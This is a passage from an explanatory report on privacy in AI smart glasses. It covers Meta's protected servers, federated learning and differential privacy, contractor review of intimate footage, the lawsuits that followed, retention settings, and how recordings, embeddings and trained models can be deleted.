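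The phone offers a compromise because it has a larger battery and more memory. But local processing doesn't necessarily protect bystanders. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) describes three face-recognition models, about 100 megabytes in total, in the Android app for Meta's glasses. Buchodi ran them on a test photo. The software detected the face, converted it into 2,048 numbers, searched a database on the phone and, when it found a match, displayed "Person Recognized".

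The feature was inactive for ordinary users, and Buchodi saw no sign that Meta had sent identities to the database. But the test showed that a phone can search for a face without contacting a server. If Meta turned the feature on, local processing could hide the search from Meta, but the wearer could still learn who a stranger is.

### How a protected server answers a request

Confidential computing means processing data in server hardware designed so that even the operator can't read it. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory other software on the machine can't read. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. It works roughly like this:

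1. The device obtains an anonymous token, which proves that the request comes from a genuine app without naming the account. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
2. The server produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software at start-up and signs it with a key unique to the chip. The statement includes a random number that the device has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old one.
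3. The device checks the signature, the security-patch level and the proof that the software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If a check fails, the device sends no personal data.
4. The device encrypts the request with a key that only it and the protected server hold.
5. The server decrypts the request inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It doesn't save the request or the model's temporary working data. If the user asks a follow-up question, the device has to send the earlier conversation again.

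The relay and token make it harder to target one person. An attacker who controls a single server can't direct a chosen person's requests to it, because the system selects the server without information about who sent the request.

The log makes secret changes harder. Cloudflare can add entries but is not supposed to remove any, so if Meta gave one user a special version of the software, that version would either fail the device's check or leave a public record. But a log entry proves only that Meta has disclosed a version, and somebody still has to inspect that version for flaws. Meta gives eligible researchers the program files but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. Researchers can therefore check how the system handles a message more easily than how the model will respond to it.

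An assistant that remembers last week's conversation can't discard everything after each request. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the version for glasses stores what it keeps. Before the data leaves the protected area, the server encrypts it with a key supplied by the wearer, and Meta stores only the encrypted copy. When the wearer asks about the past, their device sends the key to a server that has passed the checks. The search also runs inside the protected area, because the pattern of database lookups could otherwise reveal something about the wearer even if every record were encrypted.

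### Which wearables use protected servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google and Meta introduced similar systems in 2025. The three systems use different hardware, but all rely on attestation and encryption.

| System | Server hardware | Use in wearables |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips and, since 2026, Google Cloud machines with Intel and NVIDIA chips | Serves Apple Intelligence, which is available on the Vision Pro |
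| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's own AI chips and AMD processors | Not on Google's glasses in November 2026 |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA chips in the WhatsApp version | Meta announced the extension to its glasses in September 2026 |

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set the pattern by requiring that a server use personal data only to fulfil the request and keep none of it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. When Apple moved some of the work to Google's data centres, it added a public record of every machine in the system. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also states that the most sensitive components must pass checks based on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so compromising one supplier shouldn't be enough to defeat the checks.

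Google runs its large models on its own chips and says that administrators can't access the programs running on them. The servers also check one another before exchanging data, because one request may pass through several. Pogorelec, however, reports only encryption on the device and in transit for Google's glasses, plus face redaction and the other safeguards described earlier. Encryption in transit stops outsiders from reading a picture on its way to Google, but Google's ordinary servers can still read it when it arrives.

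Meta designed its extension for tasks such as live transcription and recalling past events, and it may not cover every request. Under the voice notice described earlier, Meta uses recordings and transcripts to improve its products, which requires being able to read them.

### Audits and known weaknesses

The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before its launch on WhatsApp and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It chose to leave the remaining eight, all minor. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that would have let the device's check succeed on a server that wasn't safe:

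- The fingerprint didn't cover everything the server loaded, so a malicious insider could have changed its behaviour without changing the fingerprint.
- The device trusted the server's own report of its security patches, so a server with outdated, vulnerable software could have passed as up to date.
- The attestation had no proof that it was recent. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation to impersonate it indefinitely.

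Meta corrected all three, and its current design includes the random number for this reason. Trail of Bits concludes that the basic approach is sound but that other companies will probably make similar mistakes. That risk is a good argument for audits, but an audit covers only what the client includes. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 100 person-days on Google's system, but the review excluded the phone apps and the part based on AMD technology. All three of Meta's flaws arose in its use of that same technology. In a separate review of WhatsApp's message summaries, NCC Group cautions that no such review could be exhaustive.

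Some risks lie in the hardware. Researchers have published physical attacks on the AMD and Intel technology, so someone with access to a data centre might defeat protections that would stop a remote attacker. AMD also does not claim to protect against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as the timing of memory use. Meta acknowledges that the memory on its NVIDIA chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips when a model needs several, but it considers interception difficult because these connections are so fast. InfoQ (2025) relays an online commenter's objection that the hardware's manufacturer holds the keys and could be forced to share access.

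Even with these weaknesses, a protected server protects requests from insiders better than an ordinary one does. An employee with the right permissions may be able to read a request directly on an ordinary server, but on a protected one they would have to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and would risk leaving evidence.

### Training without collecting recordings

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that a promise to keep nothing can hold when a server only answers requests, but not when it trains a model. The purpose of training is to retain something from the data.

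Federated learning avoids gathering the recordings in one place. Suppose a manufacturer wants to reduce false activations of its wake-word detector. It sends the current detector to many wearers' devices. Each device trains the detector on its own recordings, including some that the wearer has marked as mistakes, and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, giving more influence to devices with more data:

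new weights = old weights + Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the update from device *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of recordings it trained on, and *n* is the total across all devices. The server then sends out the improved detector and repeats the process.

This helps with training, but it doesn't help a pair of glasses answer a question that needs a large model. Training on the device also uses more power than running the detector, so the device might train only while charging.

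A model update can reveal the recording used to compute it. In a simple type of network layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When the device trains on a single recording, the change to each weight is proportional to the output's error multiplied by one input, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. Dividing the weight's change by the constant's change gives that input. This is harder with larger networks or when an update combines several recordings, but in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training pictures and text from updates computed on small groups of examples.

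### Hiding individual updates in a total

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of updates from many devices without access to any individual update. Each pair of devices shares a secret random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel out in the total.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had 4, 7 and 1 false activations last week, and the manufacturer wants only the total. Ana and Ben share the mask 58, Ana and Chloe share 71, and Ben and Chloe share 34. The devices use only the numbers 0 to 99 and wrap around at either end, so 133 becomes 33 and −17 becomes 83.

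| Wearer | True value | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 + 58 + 71 = 133 | 33 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 − 58 + 34 = −17 | 83 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 − 71 − 34 = −104 | 96 |

The values sent add up to 212, which becomes 12, the correct total. Ana's 33 alone reveals nothing to the server, because with random masks any other number was equally likely. A model update is masked the same way, with a separate mask for each number.

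If Chloe's battery dies before she sends her value, the masks she shared with the others don't cancel. The server gets 33 + 83, which becomes 16 instead of the correct 11. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) by having each device give the others encrypted pieces of its secrets in advance. If enough devices remain, they can help the server remove the missing device's masks.

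The total can still expose someone. If Ben and Chloe tell the server their values, it can subtract their combined 8 from the total of 12 and learn Ana's. A dishonest operator could do the same by filling the rest of a person's group with fake devices. Even with honest participants, comparing two totals that differ only in whether one person is included reveals that person's value.

### Adding noise to model training

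Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the total or from the finished model. Each device first shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length, which caps any one wearer's influence. The server can then add random noise to the sum, or each device can add a small share so that wearers don't have to trust the server to add it. With 10,000 devices, each needs to add noise only a hundredth as large as the total required, because the sum of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of devices.

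The cost depends heavily on the number of participants. Consider a model with a million weights, where the noise added to each number in the sum has a standard deviation equal to the maximum length of one update. Across a million numbers, this noise has a combined length about 1,000 times that maximum. Dividing by the number of wearers gives the noise in the average:

| Wearers in each round | Length of noise relative to the largest possible average update |
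|---|---|
| 100 | 10 times as long |
| 10,000 | One tenth as long |
| 1,000,000 | One thousandth as long |

Training can tolerate much noise because random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but each round also weakens the privacy guarantee. A company with millions of wearers can therefore train privately with much less loss of accuracy than a laboratory with the few dozen volunteers typical of movement and gaze studies.

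Image tests give some idea of the loss in accuracy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) reports 97% accuracy on handwritten digits at an ε of 8, compared with 98.3% without differential privacy. On a harder set of small photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73%. Later methods have narrowed the gap. However, an ε of 8 is a weak privacy guarantee. These tests also protected single pictures, whereas a wearer may contribute thousands of recordings, and hiding all of them takes more noise.

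For gaze, the loss depends on how precise the result has to be. For *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2019), Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues recorded 20 people reading in virtual reality and added noise to the gaze data itself rather than to a model's training. The noise prevented software from identifying the readers or inferring their gender, but the software could still recognise the type of document well. Recognising a document type requires only a general pattern of eye movement, while selecting keys by gaze requires more precision.

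Overall accuracy can also hide large losses for some people. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups with little training data. An activity detector trained this way might work well for most wearers but miss a fall by someone who uses crutches, because limiting each person's influence on the model also limits what it learns from unusual movement.

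### Which adversary each method stops

Each method addresses a different adversary, so a manufacturer may need several of them. The table assumes that each one works as intended.

| Method | Who it stops | Who can still learn something |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Any recipient or thief who wants the detail left out | Anyone who receives what remains |
| On-device processing | The server's operator, and anyone who breaks into the server | Apps on the device, and the maker if it changes the software |
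| Confidential computing | The server's operator and staff | Someone who exploits a flaw or has physical access |
| Federated learning alone | Anyone looking for a central store of recordings | A server that analyses individual updates |
| Secure aggregation | A server that wants to see one person's update | Anyone who studies the total, or a server working with most of the participants |
| Differential privacy | Anyone who studies the total or the finished model | Whoever sees the data before the noise is added |

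The device maker remains the hardest adversary to stop, because it writes the software that controls what data leaves the glasses. The glasses can use attestation to check Meta's server, but the wearer has no equivalent way to check the glasses. An update could send a second, unprotected copy of a recording elsewhere, and outside researchers would have to examine the software or its network traffic to find it.

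## Human review, retention periods and user settings

Companies that run assistants on ordinary servers can store wearers' requests, show them to human reviewers and train models on them. In February 2026, contract workers in Kenya told Swedish reporters that they had watched people undress and have sex in footage from Meta's glasses. Lawsuits followed, and in September Meta added a setting that stops it from storing, reviewing or training on pictures from AI requests. But in the United States, wearers still can't use voice control without Meta storing what they say. Bystanders have no settings, and a wearer can't consent for them.

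### Four uses of one request

The table lists processing, storage, review and training separately, using the example of a wearer who asks the assistant about a building. Privacy settings and news reports often present the four as a single choice.

| Use | What happens to the picture | What the wearer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | A model analyses it to answer the question | The answer |
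| Storage | The company keeps it after answering | Features that depend on old pictures, such as visual reminders |
| Human review | A contractor labels it or checks the answer | Nothing immediate |
| Training | The company uses it to adjust a later model | Nothing immediate |

Refusing storage normally rules out later human review and training too, because the company can't use a picture it has already deleted. If a user refuses only training, the company could still keep the picture and have someone check the assistant's answer about it. A company can also train on pictures that no person has looked at.

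### What the workers in Nairobi reported

The newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* investigated Sama, a company based in Kenya that labelled images, video and speech for Meta. Its workers drew boxes around objects, named them and checked transcripts to create training examples for Meta's models. The reporters interviewed more than thirty Sama employees, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*. All spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals.

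The workers described clips of people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, and others showing bank cards. They also checked written exchanges with the assistant, some about crimes or protests, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. One worker doubted that the people in the videos knew they were recording. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) mentions a pair of glasses left on a bedside table that captured the wearer's partner without the partner's consent.

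Former Meta employees told the reporters that software automatically blurs faces in this material but sometimes misses them in difficult light. That fits the earlier tests of EgoBlur, which missed more faces in dark scenes. Even perfect face blurring would have left the bodies and bank cards visible.

The evidence that contractors saw intimate footage is fairly strong. Several workers gave similar accounts, the former Meta employees confirmed that the blurring fails, and Meta doesn't deny using contractors. But the interviews can't show how common such footage was, because people remember shocking clips better than dull ones.

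The reporters asked Meta where the reviewed images came from, how it audits subcontractors and how long it stores recordings. Meta replied after two months with a statement that described how data moves from the glasses to the phone and pointed to its terms. Those terms mention human review but not where it takes place. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that Meta later told the BBC it filters the data before review.

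Buyers were unlikely to learn any of this in a shop. The reporters' tests showed that not all data stayed in the phone app, but many of the staff at the ten eyewear stores they visited in Sweden said that all of it did.

### Regulators' questions and the end of Sama's contract

The UK's privacy regulator called the claims "concerning" and wrote to Meta to ask how it meets its legal duties, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes wide open*. Italy's regulator had already sent Meta formal questions about the glasses.

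In the EU, the reviewers' location also matters. A lawyer at Sweden's privacy regulator told the reporters that if Meta is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, the GDPR's protections must extend to its subcontractors abroad. The EU hasn't formally recognised Kenya's privacy protections as adequate, so Meta would need another legal safeguard to send European footage there. Meta didn't answer when asked whether it had one.

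Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports Sama's claim that the decision affected 1,108 workers. But in August, a Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the company still sometimes used contractors to review what people share with its assistant.

### The lawsuits and the bystander class

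On 4 March 2026, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a proposed class action against Meta and the glasses-maker Luxottica of America. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that contractors in Kenya labelled the footage. Meta disputes the allegations and says many other companies review data in the same way.

The outcome may depend largely on how a court weighs the advertising against the small print. Meta's terms state that its review of conversations with the assistant can be "automated or manual". Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer quoted by Gioino, said that the privacy policy, read closely, contains no promise to avoid such review, but he was unsure whether Meta was legally liable. The buyers argue that the slogan led them to expect something different.

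Bystanders never accepted those terms. On 31 August, the plaintiffs added a class of people whom the glasses had recorded but who had not bought or worn them (Hong, 2026, *'Feeding the beast'*). In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs argue that even someone who noticed the glasses and agreed to be filmed had not agreed to Meta storing the footage and people overseas inspecting it. They also allege that bystanders' faces, bodies and voices became part of Meta's AI systems (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*).

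More than 70 users were suing over Meta's smart glasses by late September, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026), which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. The allegations remain unproven. US senators have also asked whether the glasses' images of strangers are used to train AI, according to Komando's *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (2026).

In Europe, several groups want to stop or restrict sales of camera glasses. On 26 November, Dutch organisations asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, require changes to those already sold, and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, expects a ruling by 24 December. On 24 November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban, alleging that buyers weren't told they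 could break privacy law by using the glasses in public. The Dutch privacy regulator has examined six models of camera glasses and advises consumers not to buy any for general use for now.

### What a wearer of Meta's glasses can refuse

Reports about the Sama footage differ on whether wearers had a choice. Gioino wrote in March that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. UploadVR's *Subcontractors see intimate Meta AI visual queries from smart glasses* states that Meta's assistant offered no way to opt out.

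The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement. Meta's statements refer to content that people "share" with its assistant, and a wearer shares a picture by asking about something in view. Before September 2026, a wearer could therefore avoid review only by not using the camera for AI.

*Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reported the new "Store visual data from AI experiences" setting, described earlier, on 24 September. Wearers have to turn it off themselves. Reports from before that date are therefore out of date on pictures, but not on voice.

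The next table combines Meta's voice notice with the accounts by Engadget and The News International.

| Data from the glasses | Kept by Meta by default | Reviewed by people | Used for training | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos the wearer takes | No; 30 days with cloud storage on | Only if shared | Only if shared | Don't share them, and leave cloud storage off |
| Pictures taken for an AI request | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Turn off storage of visual data |
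| Voice recordings and transcripts in the US | Up to a year | Sometimes | Yes | Delete them afterwards, or give up voice control |
| Voice recordings in the EU | The wearer can refuse | Only if stored | Only if stored | Turn off storage |

In 2025, Meta said pictures stay on the phone unless the wearer shares them, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). Meta's statement applies only to saved photos, not to pictures the glasses take to answer a question.

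Several settings also have similar names. "Cloud media" controls the backup of saved photos, while "Additional Data" covers Meta's information about how people use their devices and doesn't include photos or videos. Contractors could still see the pictures of someone who turned off only these two settings, though that person might reasonably believe otherwise. The visual-data setting doesn't affect anything the wearer shares with the assistant through Messenger or Instagram.

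### How voice choices narrowed in 2025

Meta told customers by email on 29 April 2025 that they could no longer refuse voice storage. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reports that Meta also announced in the email that the assistant could always use the camera unless the wearer turned off "Hey Meta". According to The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default*, wearers who didn't want Meta to keep their recordings could delete them by hand or disable voice control.

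EMARKETER's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses users lose opt-out as Meta prioritizes AI training* compares this with Amazon's approach to Alexa, its voice assistant. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let some Echo speakers process voice recordings on the device instead of sending them to its servers. Owners could still tell Amazon not to save the recordings after processing, whereas Meta removed a choice about storage.

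The rules also depend on where the wearer lives. According to The Decoder's account of the Swedish investigation, Meta stores voice recordings for product improvement only with active consent. This contradicts the American notice, probably because the Swedish reporters read the European terms. Engadget confirms that wearers can refuse storage in the EU but not in the US.

An assistant can still work when its wearer refuses to have voice recordings stored. On Ray-Ban Stories, Meta's first camera glasses, wearers could turn voice storage off and keep using voice controls. Meta deleted each recording as soon as it had processed it, and reviewers never heard it. On Quest headsets, Meta stores transcripts by default but keeps voice recordings only if the wearer chooses to store them. Meta therefore keeps recordings from its current glasses as a matter of policy, not technical necessity.

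UploadVR reports that Amazon, Google and Apple have also had people check requests to their assistants. Apple made human review opt-in for Siri after newspapers reported in 2019 that its contractors had heard private conversations, and Google lets people opt out of it for Gemini. Google also promises not to train on any pictures from Gemini requests on its new glasses.

### Why companies keep recordings

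Meta's main reason for human review is that its software can't reliably detect its own mistakes. If a wearer asks for the next song and the glasses do something else, a reviewer who hears the recording can tell what went wrong. Meta also wants examples of regional dialects and accents. An assistant trained mostly on one kind of speech would misunderstand other speakers more often, so collecting them benefits some wearers.

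Meta expects a model trained on local information to better reflect Europe's languages, geography and cultural references, according to *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a Sunglass Hut guide for shop staff. According to the guide, Meta began using Europeans' exchanges with its assistant for this training on 27 May 2026.

Stored recordings can also help wearers check up on the company. The owner who complained in October about recordings made without "Hey Meta" found them in the app's voice log. Ray-Ban Stories wearers with voice storage off couldn't hear or view their recordings, which would have made such a fault harder to notice.

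These are good reasons to keep some recordings, but they don't explain why Meta needs a year of them from nearly every American wearer. Reviewers can listen to only a small sample, and Meta could ask people with under-represented accents to volunteer.

Meta's protections during review are also limited. It restricts reviewers' access and changes the pitch of voices before they listen. The pitch change should stop most reviewers from recognising a friend's voice, but it doesn't remove any names and addresses spoken in the recording. Software may still be able to identify the speaker, since a comparably simple voice change gave almost no protection in the 2026 VoicePrivacy tests.

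### The case for short automatic expiry

The retention period determines how much a thief, a court order or a curious employee could expose at any one time. Suppose a wearer makes 20 requests a day and the glasses activate by mistake once in every 10 hours of wear, for 12 hours a day. Once the device has been in use for longer than the retention period, the company holds this many recordings:

| Retention period | Requests held | Accidental recordings held |
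|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7,300 | 438 |
| 90 days | 1,800 | 108 |
| 30 days | 600 | 36 |
| 1 day | 20 | about 1 |

Reducing the retention period from a year to 30 days would remove about 92% of the stored recordings. It would also protect wearers who never open the settings, since they would not have to remember to delete recordings themselves. Engadget's reporter warns that even people who rarely talk to the assistant may be surprised by how many recordings they find.

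Privacy regulators generally favour early deletion. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), the French privacy regulator's compilation of its G7 counterparts' positions, states that companies should in theory delete raw data once they have extracted what they need. It adds that several jurisdictions prohibit storing data "just in case" it becomes useful. Japan's regulator sets no fixed period, but expects businesses to try to delete or anonymise data without delay once they have achieved their stated purpose. A broad purpose such as "improving products" weakens that rule, because a company can always claim it hasn't achieved it yet.

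Accidental recordings are the hardest to justify keeping, because the wearer didn't ask for anything. Meta deletes them within 90 days of its systems detecting the mistake. If the systems never detect it, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year, like any other.

If recordings expire quickly, engineers can't investigate faults reported after the deletion, and they have fewer examples of rare errors. Keeping a short default period but storing volunteers' recordings for longer would solve part of this problem, though the volunteers might not speak or behave like other wearers. Quick expiry also doesn't prevent a contractor from watching an intimate clip on the first day, so wearers would still need a choice about whether people can review their recordings.

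### Why a wearer's consent doesn't cover bystanders

A wearer who accepts Meta's terms can agree to the use of their own data, but not other people's. People nearby may not know that the glasses have a camera, and CNIL notes that getting consent from people in the background of a recording can be practically impossible.

Sunglass Hut's guide tells staff that wearers are responsible for getting people's consent before they take a photo or video. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't settle what Meta may do with the picture. Someone who agrees to appear in a friend's holiday photo has not agreed to let a contractor label it or a company train AI on it. Consent also has to be informed, and the wearer may not know enough about Meta's practices to explain them.

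Under its household exemption, the GDPR doesn't apply to people who use data for purely personal purposes, such as sending a video to a relative. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, explains that the exemption doesn't extend to the company that provides the glasses or the assistant. If that company analyses a picture of other people to answer the wearer's question, it can be a controller with its own duties towards those people, and it shouldn't rely on the wearer to inform them.

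The wearer's choice about AI training could also affect their own legal position. Krempl (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* that Hamburg's data protection officer thinks people lose the household exemption if they film uninvolved strangers or allow Meta to use the data for AI training. The EDPB takes the less strict view that regulators should interpret the exemption narrowly and decide case by case.

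Bystanders also get less warning of pictures taken for AI features than of ordinary photos. On newer models, Meta keeps the recording light off when an AI feature uses the camera. It argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time, and that someone who wants a menu translated doesn't intend to save or share the picture. Meta leaves its own use of the picture out of this argument. According to Sunglass Hut's guide, the light does stay on during live AI sessions.

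In a study by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence, 61% of adults didn't recognise the light on smart glasses as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, as Soares reports.

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", provided that the interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The position that EU member states agreed in October 2026 would explicitly recognise AI training as a possible legitimate interest. It would also drop the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. People could still object under the existing rules, but a company could sometimes continue despite an objection.

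Neither version would help someone who doesn't know about the recording. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who co-founded HateAid, calls this the first hurdle. A bystander who does find out can't change settings or delete files in the wearer's app, so they have to ask the wearer or complain to the company. The company may be unable to find the right pictures without searching its stored images for the bystander's face, which would create a new privacy risk.

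## Deleting recordings, derived data and trained models

When a wearer deletes a recording, it may disappear from the app immediately while copies and derived data remain in several other places. A company can erase an ordinary file, or make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key. Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is much harder. The dependable method is to retrain the model without it, and tests in 2025 showed that cheaper methods often leave the information recoverable. A court order or the sale of the company can also change what happens to the data. Wearers rarely get proof of deletion.

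### The copies of one recording

Suppose a wearable assistant records a dinner at which a friend mentions her new address, and the wearer deletes the recording the next day. The table lists where the address could still exist in typical designs, though few products have every kind of copy.

| Copy | What erases it | What often delays or prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses or pendant | A delete command, or automatic deletion after transfer | The device is off or out of range |
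| Phone | Deletion in the app and the photo library | A "recently deleted" folder, or the phone's own backup |
| Company's main store | Deletion on the server | A grace period, or a legal duty to keep evidence |
| Backups | Expiry of the whole backup | Companies rarely edit single records inside a backup |
| Reviewers' systems | Deletion by the contractor | The company has to know who received the file |
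| Transcript and summary | A separate deletion in each database | The text may have a different ID from the sound |
| Numerical representation | Removal from the search index | Some indexes only hide an entry until the next rebuild |
| Assistant memory | Deletion of the remembered fact | One memory may combine several conversations |
| Model weights | Retraining without the recording | Cost |

Many services delete in two stages. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). If a company restores a backup made before a deletion request, the deleted recording comes back unless the company keeps a list of deletions and reapplies it.

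To delete derived data, the company needs a record of everything it made from each recording. Removing names before training can make this harder, because the company can't find a wearer's pictures in a training set if it can't tell whose they are. Some copies are also outside the company's control. For example, VisionClaw's memory can be stored on the wearer's own computer, so deleting data from Google's servers wouldn't affect it.

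### Overwriting and its limits

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that tells the system where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until something else takes their place. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the second revision of the guidance known as SP 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide erasure into three levels:

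- Clearing replaces the data everywhere that a user can reach through the device's normal interface. It stops simple attempts at recovery.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with advanced laboratory techniques, and the device may still be usable.
- Destroying has the same effect on the data but ruins the device, for example by melting or burning it.

Overwriting works well on magnetic disks. Some organisations used to overwrite them up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

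Glasses and phones use flash memory, where overwriting is less reliable. Flash cells wear out, so the drive spreads new data across them and holds some in reserve. Software that tries to overwrite a recording may therefore write to different cells and leave the original data intact. In one example in the guidelines, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but the user can access only 900. Overwriting those 900 could leave up to 124 gigabytes of old data on the drive.

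Many small devices offer only a factory reset. This counts as clearing if the device's own interface gives no way to get the data back. Such a reset should stop an ordinary buyer of second-hand glasses from finding the previous owner's videos, but a laboratory might still be able to recover them.

Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing a whole device to erasing part of it, because parts of a file may have spread to places the software can't reach. A company can do this when it retires a drive, but not every time one of the thousands of customers whose recordings are on that drive deletes a conversation.

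### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure avoids this problem by destroying the encryption key and leaving the scrambled data where it is. A company could set it up as follows:

1. It encrypts each recording with a separate key before storing it.
2. It encrypts those keys with a "wrapping" key that belongs to the wearer's account.
3. To delete one recording, it destroys that recording's key. To delete the account, it destroys the wrapping key, which makes every recording unreadable.

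Deleting the encryption key usually takes a fraction of a second, and it also works on backups, provided they contain only encrypted copies. An attacker would then have to guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a computer testing a trillion per second would need about five billion billion years on average.

Destroying the key doesn't work if the company first stored the recording unencrypted, or if a copy of the key survives. A company that backs up both its keys and its data can restore both. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore warn against relying on key destruction when keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is confident it knows where every copy went. According to the announcement of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the final text also clarifies when a company may rely on keys it manages outside the storage device.

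Destroying the encryption key may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage, because the company that owns the data often has no access to the physical drives. Destroying the key doesn't affect anything that has left the encrypted store, such as a clip on a contractor's computer or a transcript that another program saved without encryption.

Meta's planned design for its glasses would encrypt stored history with a key supplied by the wearer, which could give wearers unusual control. If the only copy of the key were on the wearer's device, the wearer could make the history unreadable by deleting the key, and Meta would not have to do anything.

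### Checking an erasure

The NIST guidelines distinguish verification, which checks whether the erasure procedure finished without errors, from validation, which is a judgement about whether it removed the data. For example, a machine that erases disks with a strong magnetic field can run without errors on a flash drive and leave all the data in place, so the procedure would pass verification but should fail validation.

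After erasing a device, the organisation should normally complete a certificate listing the device's model and serial number, the erasure method and tool, how the result was checked, and who signed it off. The certificate is good evidence that the drive was erased. But it doesn't record whose recordings were on the drive or where else they were stored, so a wearer can't use it to confirm that a particular conversation has been deleted.

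### Reconstructing content from numbers

To search a wearer's history by meaning, an assistant can convert each transcript or picture into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Similar content produces similar lists, so a search for "Where is she living now?" can find the dinner conversation even though the wording differs. An embedding looks meaningless to a person, so a company might consider it safe to keep after deleting the original.

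In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model generates a draft, compares the draft's embedding with the target embedding, and revises the draft over several rounds. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words each). In a test on clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names.

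Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, and this attack depends on access to the program that made the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such access is not always necessary. The researchers translated embeddings from an unknown program into those of a familiar one, without examples of the same text embedded by both, and extracted sensitive information about the original documents. An attacker who steals only the search index might therefore learn what people talked about.

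Face embeddings, the numbers that a face-recognition system stores, have a similar weakness. Mai, Cao and colleagues generated pictures of faces from them (*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, 2018). At a setting that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, the system matched 95.2% of these pictures to the original photo and 58.1% to a different photo of the same person. Unlike a password, a face can't easily be changed after a leak, so a company that deletes a photo should also delete its embedding.

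### The Alexa case and orders to delete models

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of failing to delete transcripts of what children had said to Alexa from all of its databases after their parents asked for deletion. The FTC also alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent intervened, and failed to fix known problems with deleting location data. According to the FTC, Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them.

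Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case. The order required it to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and barred it from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve any data product. Amazon responded that customers can delete both recordings and transcripts, or have recordings expire after three or 18 months.

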